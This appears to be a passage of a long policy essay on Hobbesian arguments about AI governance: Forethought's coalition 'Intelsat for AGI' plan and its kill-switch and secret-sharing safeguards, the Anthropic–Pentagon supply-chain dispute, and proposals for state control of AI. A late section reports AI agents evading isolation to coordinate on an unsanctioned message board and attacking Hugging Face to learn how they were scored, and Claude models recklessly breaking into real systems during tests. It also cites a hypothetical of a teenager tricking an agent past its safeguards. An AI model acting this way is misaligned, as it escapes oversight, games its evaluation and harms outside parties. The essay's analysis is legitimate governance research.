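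These contacts show that rivals can talk about AI, and set up a way to warn each other, without a sovereign above them. This is consistent with Hobbes, who thought leagues between states could be useful. But the contacts barely test the premise about unenforceable promises, because an incident channel serves both governments' interests even if they keep racing. Neither country has promised anything that would require a sacrifice, such as slowing down, letting the other inspect its data centres or limiting its training runs.

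On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent inspectors could supply the assurance that Hassabis and Amodei asked for, but they could not force the United States or China to let them in. Both countries can veto Security Council action, and could also veto an inspection under MIRI's draft.

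## A coalition monopoly designed to restrain its leader, January 2026

On 26 January 2026, the research organisation Forethought released a series of papers and notes on how a group of democracies might build superintelligence together. MIRI's draft treaty, published two months earlier, would stop every country from building it. The democracies would have a monopoly, as MAGIC would have had, but much of the design is meant to stop their strongest member, the United States, from taking the superintelligence for itself. The series shares only the structure of Hobbes's argument.

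### Why the first project might become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts by assuming that people can align AI. Whoever builds the first AGI then has to decide what to align it to. The obvious choice is a written constitution, with the project's governing board settling anything unclear and approving changes. By default, the board would control how the AGI and its successors behave.

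If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could give some of this power back, for instance by sharing the weights with other governments, but nobody could make it do so. The project would then be a world government in practice, although nobody had set out to create one.

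Forethought called the possibility that an AI project could end up ruling the world speculative but worth taking seriously. This is more likely if progress is fast, lasts a long time and doesn't depend on outside suppliers. A company is the least likely to end up in that position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the main chipmaking countries would be harder to restrain from outside, so its internal restraints matter more.

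Forethought concluded that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a project run by several governments, and by democracies in particular. It argued that the arrangement should be temporary, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. It also argued that countries should have fixed shares of the votes, since otherwise a country that could create digital citizens might outvote everyone else. Outsiders should get real benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, it said, or they may steal the weights or attack the data centres.

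Forethought said it held these conclusions weakly. It claimed only that the world government scenario makes each feature more desirable, not that any of them is desirable overall. A footnote in the LessWrong forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* acknowledges that a government project might handle misaligned AI less competently than a company would, and might concentrate power more because governments face fewer checks.

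Another footnote gives a simple model of why several governments are safer than one. Suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to be an autocrat. If $n$ leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy, and their characters are independent, the risk is

$$0.2^n.$$

With one leader it is 20 per cent, and with four it is 0.16 per cent. The leaders' independence is doubtful, since allied leaders face the same crises and the strongest can put pressure on the rest. The value of $n$ is an even bigger problem, because $n$ is the number of leaders whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs, which may be much smaller than the number of members.

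### The design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the details and a draft treaty, under the name "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip industry, so that China might be willing to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy into the project as ordinary members.

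Members would fund the project and share its profits. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepted that this would bring AGI sooner, but thought the extra speed worthwhile if the project gained a large enough lead to slow down later, when AI systems could help with safety research.

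Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, nobody could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP to train a model without the project's approval, and inspectors would have to check that an approved model was not learning to automate AI research. The threshold is a thousand times MIRI's upper limit. At the speed MIRI assumed, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would take almost four months to reach the threshold.

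Countries that stayed out but did not train such models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members, but Forethought did not propose air strikes.

Two technical safeguards are meant to restrain the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could decrypt them unless at least six of the nine agreed.

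### The satellite precedent

The original Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States came to share control of the technology despite its large lead. The United States could have built the network alone, and no ally had pressed it to share control. But it was losing the space race and wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

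The American government therefore negotiated with a small group of allies. In 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. Each member's votes depended on its estimated telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

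Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. This is the most encouraging part of the precedent, because a dominant country promised to renegotiate and then accepted less power. But all the parties had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. If AI set off an intelligence explosion, the American lead might grow instead, and Forethought recognised that the United States might then be less willing to give up power.

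The draft treaty for AGI requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Five years is also a long time if AI is advancing as fast as the plan assumes, and the other members might have no bargaining power left by then.

Intelsat was also much less dangerous to outsiders. The Soviet Union set up a rival network in 1971, which stayed small and threatened nobody, whereas a rival superintelligence project would be a reason for war. An ally that left Intelsat would have lost telephone and television links but kept its independence.

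### Who can outvote whom

The votes in Intelsat for AGI follow the ownership of shares.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Other members, including companies | 23% | States only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits to place on its constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

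Whether the United States can reach two-thirds alone depends on which shares count. The draft treaty allots votes in proportion to equity and gives companies none. It does not specify whether the total includes shares that companies hold or that nobody has bought yet.

| Equity that counts | American share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only (67%) | 77.6% | Yes |
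| Founders and countries in good standing (77%) | 67.5% | Yes |
| All equity (100%) | 52% | No |

On the middle reading, the American majority is very thin. If other states buy $x$ per cent of the equity from the last pool, the United States can pass a major decision alone only while

$$\frac{52}{77 + x} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{or} \quad x \le 1.$$

It would lose this power once other states had bought more than 1 per cent, but would keep it indefinitely if companies bought nearly all of that pool.

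If all equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 per cent to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15 per cent between them, so the nine together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass anything they agree on. The rest of the world could never block them, even if it bought every available share. The United States can veto any major decision, because the other countries can never have more than 48 per cent.

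The two-thirds rule is therefore a weak check on Washington. The main description of the plan also requires at least six of the nine founders to agree, which is a stronger check. The United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block it. One reader complained that the plan amounted to a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders. Under this condition, those five would still need one more vote, from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea.

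But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Since amending the treaty is a major decision, the United States could rewrite it alone on either of the first two readings and remove the other members' protections. This may be an oversight, because Forethought presented the draft as a plain-English version of the same plan and expected many of its specifics to be wrong. Restoring the condition would be easy, and the old Intelsat rule would also work. That rule required the American votes plus a fixed amount from other members, so the United States would still need allies however large its share grew.

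A more serious gap is that the list of major decisions covers deploying a model but does not clearly cover using one inside the project to design its successor. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could start an intelligence explosion even if every other member objected.

### Would the safeguards survive the host?

Because votes restrain a country only if it accepts the result when it loses, the kill switches and divided weights are there in case the United States takes control of the data centres after creating AGI.

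One standard way to divide a secret is Shamir's secret sharing. The project would encrypt the weights, turn the decryption key into a number $s$, and choose a random curve that passes through it:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5.$$

Each founder gets one point on the curve. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the points give away no partial information. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, $s = f(0)$. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders together would learn nothing about it.

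This protects weights in storage very well. But a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and the project would need to run its models almost all the time. Once six founders had agreed to that, a usable copy would be in American buildings, within reach of American soldiers and engineers. Special hardware can hide data from a machine's owner, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years, and that other parties must be able to verify that it works against insiders, which in this case would mean the host government.

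Another possibility is never to assemble the weights in one place. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) split a model's layers among many participants and regularly scrambled the connections between the pieces, so that pieces copied at different times did not fit together. The scrambling barely affected the models' performance and increased their response time by about 3 per cent. But the largest model they tested had about a billion weights, and they assumed that an attacker would control only a small fraction of the computers.

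A country that hosted half of them would break that assumption. Suppose the project split a model into ten pieces, kept three copies of each, and placed the copies at random. The host would hold at least one copy of a given piece with a probability of $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5$ per cent, and would hold all ten at once with a probability of

$$0.875^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

The United States could wait for a reshuffle that gave it every piece of the model. The founders could prevent this by always keeping some pieces abroad. The American half could not then run the model alone, but each step of the computation would have to cross a border, which would slow it down. The United States might also be able to retrain the missing pieces, though nobody has measured what that would cost for a model of this size.

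The kill switches have a similar weakness, because the country they are meant to restrain would hold the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) studied AI chips with built-in enforcement, including a system in which each group of countries could disable many of the others' chips. They suggested that rival blocs could each build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. But they doubted that such protection could resist attack without inspections, and noted that a state might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model. The state could then run the model on chips outside the project, which have no kill switch, and American companies own a great many of these chips.

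If any founder could use the switch alone, a single government could hold the project to ransom, and a hacker would need to fool only one of the nine to shut it down. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described a better version. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stop sending before anything shut down. The host could not keep the data centres running by cutting the cables, because that would block the messages too. But it would still have the chips and could try to alter them.

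In the model of autocratic leaders, a would-be autocrat in Washington needs five accomplices if the safeguards hold, so the risk is $0.2^6$, or less than 0.01 per cent. If the safeguards fail, the autocrat needs none, and the risk is 20 per cent. If the probability that they hold is $h$, the risk is about $0.2(1 - h)$, which is 10 per cent when $h$ is 0.5 and 2 per cent when $h$ is 0.9. Adding more founders would barely change these figures.

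The other founders would keep some physical power, because they would host the other half of the data centres and could stop selling chipmaking equipment and memory to the United States. That threat would be strong in the project's early years but weaker during an intelligence explosion, since a chip embargo takes months or years to do real damage and the United States would already have the chips it had seized. With today's hardware, the safeguards could not prevent a seizure, but they would probably make one slower and more visible, which could help honest American officials resist it.

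### Bureaucracy and the excluded

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) acknowledges that a project with nine governments might be slow and incompetent, and could fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI. It answers that the allies need a say in only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. This is sensible, and Intelsat worked in much the same way, but the plan then avoids bureaucracy by leaving most decisions to the country it is supposed to restrain.

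The founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought agreed that this was unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thought it might be the only feasible way to have any real international control. It also argued in *AGI and World Government* that widening the group further matters less than it seems. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by $10^8$, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. And in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

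The first of these arguments shows that a democratic coalition is far better than a dictator, which few people would deny. It doesn't show that excluded countries would lose little. They would have no vote on the values of a possible world government, and a moral view that is common in India or Nigeria but rare in the founding countries might have no one to defend it. The survey is a reason to worry about some new members, but the founders' own voters could also elect an authoritarian.

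Bostrom proposed a different way to include more people, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments. He pointed out that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He thought his plan would be quicker than a treaty because it uses existing company law, and easier to fund because much of the money would come from private investors. Rich and influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, although a president who controlled a superintelligence might not need their support. Bostrom also granted that an official partnership between governments might seem more legitimate, and that countries such as China might be more willing to close their own projects for one.

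### China and Washington

A coalition of American allies that bought up chips and trained much larger models would look threatening to China. Forethought recognised that leaving China out of the leadership could lead to racing or conflict, but presumed that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Forethought proposed inviting China to join later and giving it reasons to stay in good standing until then.

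Intelsat for AGI offers China little. It would divide half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing equally among them, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity. In return, it would have to give up frontier training and trust a promise about its sovereignty that nobody could enforce after the project succeeded. Aschenbrenner's offer also relied on an unenforceable promise. Intelsat for AGI is slightly better because several governments would have to break the promise together, but only if the safeguards against the United States work.

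It is also unclear why the United States would join. Forethought suggested that joining would save the country money, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a competitor, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. In Forethought's view, these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions.

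That argument is weakest for the parts of the plan that matter most. Washington might happily accept foreign money and a 52 per cent vote, but the proposal concedes in a footnote that it plausibly wouldn't accept switches that let foreign leaders turn off American data centres. The footnote suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This is easier to accept because Washington would keep all the chips it owned, so the plan would restrain it less.

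Forethought expected American leaders to be more willing to join if they believed an intelligence explosion was coming, because they would then give up more and threats from allies would be more serious. It thought they would more likely see AI as only about as important as electricity or the internet. In that case the main attraction of joining would be sharing the cost, but private investors were already paying much of it. Believing in an intelligence explosion could also make leaders less willing to join, since a government that expects to win control of the world has more reason to keep the project to itself.

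Forethought tentatively considered an international project the best feasible option, but it does not currently plan to continue the research. It described most of the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and published it partly in case a sudden crisis made governments want such a project quickly. In a footnote to the main proposal, its author reported becoming more hesitant since first writing it. The author now thought it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the threat premise. If progress is slow enough for competitors to keep up, the first project will not become a world government, and there is less reason to create a monopoly that needs so many safeguards.

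## State control of AI companies and the monopoly on force, 2026

Forethought designed its coalition to keep the American government from seizing superintelligence. That same winter, Anthropic was trying to restrain the government with two contract clauses. They would bar the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, from using Anthropic's AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets with no human involved. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from every company that supplies the military. Several writers then discussed state power over AI companies in terms closer to Hobbes's than those of most earlier proposals.

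### Two restrictions on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Department had always contained the two restrictions, including in July 2025, when the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

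The Department thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

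Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department the same day. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) noted that the government had never designated an American company a supply chain risk before.

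Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since Michael had emailed Amodei, "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. But she accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked.

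On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

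On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department may exclude Claude from the purchases that the second law covers, but the California ruling against the wider ban remains in effect.

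Both sides reasonably worry about what happens if they lose. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

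### Why a state might not tolerate the company

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, published *Anthropic and Alignment* on Stratechery days after the ban, just after the United States attacked Iran. He wrote that international law is "fake" because nobody has the power to enforce it against strong states. He argued that nuclear weapons matter so much for the same reason, since the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea.

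Amodei had recently compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it is creating a power base that could rival the American military. He conceded that current models were nowhere near that powerful, but he saw only two options if they were heading there. Anthropic could accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the president decide how its models were used, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

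Thompson's argument has the same structure as Hobbes's, though he doesn't name Hobbes. The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, wrote about the state's monopoly on force in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. If Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, he wrote, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each controlled one, he thought their chief executives would be warlords and every government would be subordinate to them. Smith concluded that AI companies can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, and recommended that they submit.

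Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, partly agreed with the Department. In *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional, he distinguished technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer may reasonably say that its fighter jet is not certified above a certain altitude, but it sounds wrong for it to forbid the air force to fly higher. Ball thought that Anthropic's terms were closer to policy limits, and that the military probably should not agree to them. But two administrations had agreed to them, and defence contracts often limit how the military may use a product.

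Ball objected to the Department's threat to ruin a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. The Department could instead have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept terms like the company's from their subcontractors. He saw no difference in principle between what it did and demanding everyone's search history from Google under the same threat, and he thought a government with such a power had in effect abolished private property.

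In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in May, Ball used Hobbes's name for the state and called the state a "tragic necessity". He thought people had to tolerate it because every civilisation they can conceive of needs it, though AI might one day do enough of the state's work to change that. This view is less deferential than Smith's. Someone who merely tolerates the state will ask whether each new power is necessary, and Ball had already listed milder measures that would have solved the Department's problem.

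### Can law bind the state?

Thompson's first premise, that law is only as real as the force behind it, supports a broader conclusion than he wants. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of a book by the law professor Daryl Levinson, describes the strictest form of the Hobbesian view, in which the state is the only source of law and so cannot be subject to it. On that view, constitutional law is as fake as international law, because the president commands an army and the courts do not.

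But presidents do obey courts. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and he returned them when the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them. Judges depend on officials' habit of obeying them, and on other people who would refuse to follow an official who disobeyed. That habit can break down, but an army also depends on its soldiers' willingness to obey. Thompson's own proposals depend on obedience too. He was very uncomfortable about AI surveillance and wanted new laws and accountable oversight to control it, which would be useless if nothing could bind the government.

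### From "will" to "should"

Thompson described his argument as "much more basic and brutal" than an appeal to democracy. He mainly predicted that a government will subdue any company that threatens to become as strong as its army. Smith predicted much the same when he wrote that nobody should expect a nation-state to leave such a weapon in private hands.

The prediction may well prove right eventually, but that can take a long time. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a British trading firm, had an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 and put a government board over it in 1784, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. The company's soldiers were a long way from London, and a government would probably be less patient with a rival at home. Even so, the kind of third option that Smith ruled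 out lasted for 85 years.

Even if the prediction is correct, it gives Amodei only a practical reason to give way, just as a robber's gun is a reason to hand over a wallet. It does not give Congress a reason to authorise a seizure, or voters a reason to support one. Hobbes held that even a conqueror can claim obedience only from people he protects, a condition that Thompson's phrase "might makes right" leaves out.

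Thompson and Smith need the lesser evil premise to conclude that the state should control AI. They support it mainly by pointing out that Americans elect the president and Congress but cannot vote Amodei out. Thompson also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asking who would decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". If a contract uses such words, the supplier ends up making judgements about military policy, which is a good reason for the Department to refuse Anthropic's terms.

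It is a weaker reason to trust the Department with unrestricted use. Ball warned against equating democratic control with government control, and the dispute shows how much the two can differ. Congress had not voted on whether AI may combine the location data that agencies already buy into a picture of everyone's life. A rule of "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the decision to officials. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that the phrase offers no protection, because the Department could not be expected to obey the law. The appeals court's ruling is some evidence against this view, but Lin's ruling is evidence for a milder version.

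The designation also did poorly by Yudkowsky's standard that force should be predictable. Anthropic could not easily have predicted that terms the government accepted in July would get the company labeled a national security threat by March.

Thompson criticised Amodei for wanting to deny China advanced chips. He argued that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, a China without AI would do best to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make the chips, so that nobody could have it. But this argument, another case of Hobbes's anticipation, would apply just as much to an American government that took control of the laboratories and kept their best models for itself. Whether China would attack depends on what it expects to lose, and it would probably fear a superintelligence controlled by the Pentagon at least as much as one controlled by Anthropic.

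### How much power does a veto give?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The undisputed facts in Lin's order suggest that this veto was weak. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Department had promised to follow the restrictions, and Anthropic could enforce that promise only by going to court or refusing to supply the next model. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

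Refusing to sell is very different from commanding an army, but a refusal can still matter. Its importance depends on how many other companies could do the same job. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will want to use AI for abusive surveillance, and that each company has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to help. If only one company has a good enough model, the chance that the abuse happens falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If four companies do, and they decide independently, officials can ask each in turn, and the chance is

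$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^4) \approx 3.4\%.$$

The same reasoning applies to uses the country needs. If each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, a sole supplier would block one request in ten, while four independent suppliers would all refuse only one in 10,000. Competition therefore makes a company's veto a weaker safeguard but also much less of a threat to the military. The numbers are illustrative, and real companies' decisions are not independent. After seeing what the government did to Anthropic, the others may be more willing to agree.

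Thompson's argument would be much stronger against a single company that had left the others far behind. In February 2026 the Department had another supplier within hours. The change was still disruptive, because until then only Claude was available for classified work, and Trump gave the Department six months to phase it out. If a supplier withdrew during a war, six months could be a very long time. A government worried about this could keep two suppliers ready, or require long notice before either could leave.

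### A monopoly on force or on tools?

The state's monopoly on force does not cover everything useful for fighting. Federal law lets private owners register a tank's working main gun, although Smith said that an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. Private companies also build the army's tanks. The government keeps its monopoly by controlling who may have these weapons and punishing misuse, so it does not have to own the factories.

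AI is also harder to classify than a tank because most people use it for ordinary work. Smith compared it to a car, which a driver can use to kill a crowd. Governments let people own cars anyway because restricting them like guns would devastate the economy, and he accepted that keeping the public away from AI agents would do similar damage. He still thought agents were dangerous enough to regulate as weapons. He imagined a heartbroken teenager called Eric who tricks an AI agent into ignoring its safeguards, has it design a lethal virus with a long incubation period, and tells it to find a laboratory that will make the virus and mail it to him.

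The example is frightening, but it does not support giving the state a monopoly on AI. Eric needs a laboratory, and the government could require laboratories to check what they make and for whom. It could also require AI companies to test their safeguards, or to keep the most dangerous abilities from anonymous customers. Smith asked only for AI agents to be regulated, and he mentioned licensing and monitoring as well as centralised control.

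In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argued that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Officials often make such comparisons, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in February 2025 when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons pointed out that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released AI model does damage later, through large-scale misuse. She cited two other writers who noted that the nuclear field has no equivalent to publicly releasing a technology that anyone can use and improve. A system designed to guard a launch decision would therefore miss much of the danger from AI.

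The comparison with the Manhattan Project also makes state control of AI look less harmful than it would be. The project made bombs for the government alone, and civilians lost nothing when the government kept them. A government that took over AI today would control a tool that people use for law, medicine, journalism and political campaigns, including campaigns against the government, and it could decide who got the best version. This makes the lesser evil premise much harder to defend for AI than for bombs.

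A supporter of state control could reply that the government needs to own only the most powerful models and can leave older ones to the public. The public would lose less that way, but the government would not gain a lasting monopoly, because an American takeover would not reach the Chinese companies that give away models nearly as good.

Thompson thinks open-source AI is ultimately safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI. This fits badly with his nuclear comparison, since few people think cities would be safer if everyone had a nuclear bomb. He could answer that spreading AI widely stops any one company from rivalling the state. That answer is consistent, but it does nothing about Eric, and it implies that the remedy for a dangerously powerful Anthropic may be more competition.

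### Attacks that nobody ordered

The case for leaving AI to private developers weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

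In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

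These incidents both support and weaken Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Department. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes reality for a simulation should not choose whom to kill, so Anthropic was right to call Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. But the company also failed to contain its own models, which is a reason not to let it alone decide what is safe.

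The break-ins are harder to fit into a theory about the monopoly on force. A government keeps its monopoly by deterring people who might use force without permission. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no reason to think the threat of prison deters an AI agent. The government can only threaten the people who build and run the agents, and hope those people become more careful.

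A state can control AI companies without owning them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Lawsuits may work well for accidents of this size, but no company could pay the damages for an accident that killed millions of people, so governments also need rules that apply beforehand.

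Nationalisation would not solve the technical problem, since government employees would run the same kinds of models and could make the same configuration mistakes. They might have less reason to hurry if no competitor was close behind, but they would find it easier to keep their mistakes secret, and an outside evaluator such as METR would probably have much more trouble getting access.

### Nationalisation from the left

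In October and November 2026, Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who helped report Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, called for nationalising the AI companies. He argued from the left, where the case for state control need not depend on a monopoly on force. A socialist can hold that a technology that may replace much of the workforce should belong to the public even if it could never threaten an army. This argument also avoids Thompson's problem, because it starts from a claim about who ought to own AI and does not have to derive that claim from a prediction about what governments will do.

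The US constitution makes confiscation difficult, because the government has to pay fair value for property it takes. Buying the leading laboratories would cost at least hundreds of billions of dollars, but much less if they ran out of money and needed rescuing. In 2009 the government acquired about 60 per cent of General Motors through such a rescue, though it sold the last of its shares within five years.

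A publicly owned laboratory would still need somebody to run it. The government that would own it includes the Department of War and that department's National Security Agency, whose surveillance Snowden exposed. Supporters of nationalisation could propose a public corporation with an independent board. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has a board confirmed by the Senate, but in 2025 Trump dismissed enough directors to leave it unable to make major decisions. Unless a law protected the directors and the courts enforced it, public ownership would mean control by whoever was president. Ball worried about this same gap between the government and the people, and an argument from the left has to address it too.

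### Control without ownership

The US government already has a great deal of power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026).

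This episode is evidence against the idea that AI companies are close to rivalling the state, since a single letter was enough to shut down two of the most capable models in the world. It also reflects poorly on how the state uses its power. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The order's legal basis was doubtful, because it is not obvious that a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export.

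Rasser did not claim that the order was retaliation for the earlier dispute, and he accepted that the government's concern might have been justified. He objected that no trusted process existed to check the claim, so the government took one technology company's word over another's. He proposed that Congress create an agency to review the security of advanced models from every developer. It would have emergency powers, enough staff and money to use them well, and protection against capture by industry or politicians.

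An agency like this would be an alternative to both overthrowing the state and submitting to whatever it demands. Companies would have to obey the agency, and the agency would have to follow rules set by Congress. This is compatible with Smith's argument, because a state that uses force according to law still has a monopoly on it. The agency might still be too slow, or its leaders might do what the president wanted. But a company would at least know what evidence the government needed to shut down a model.

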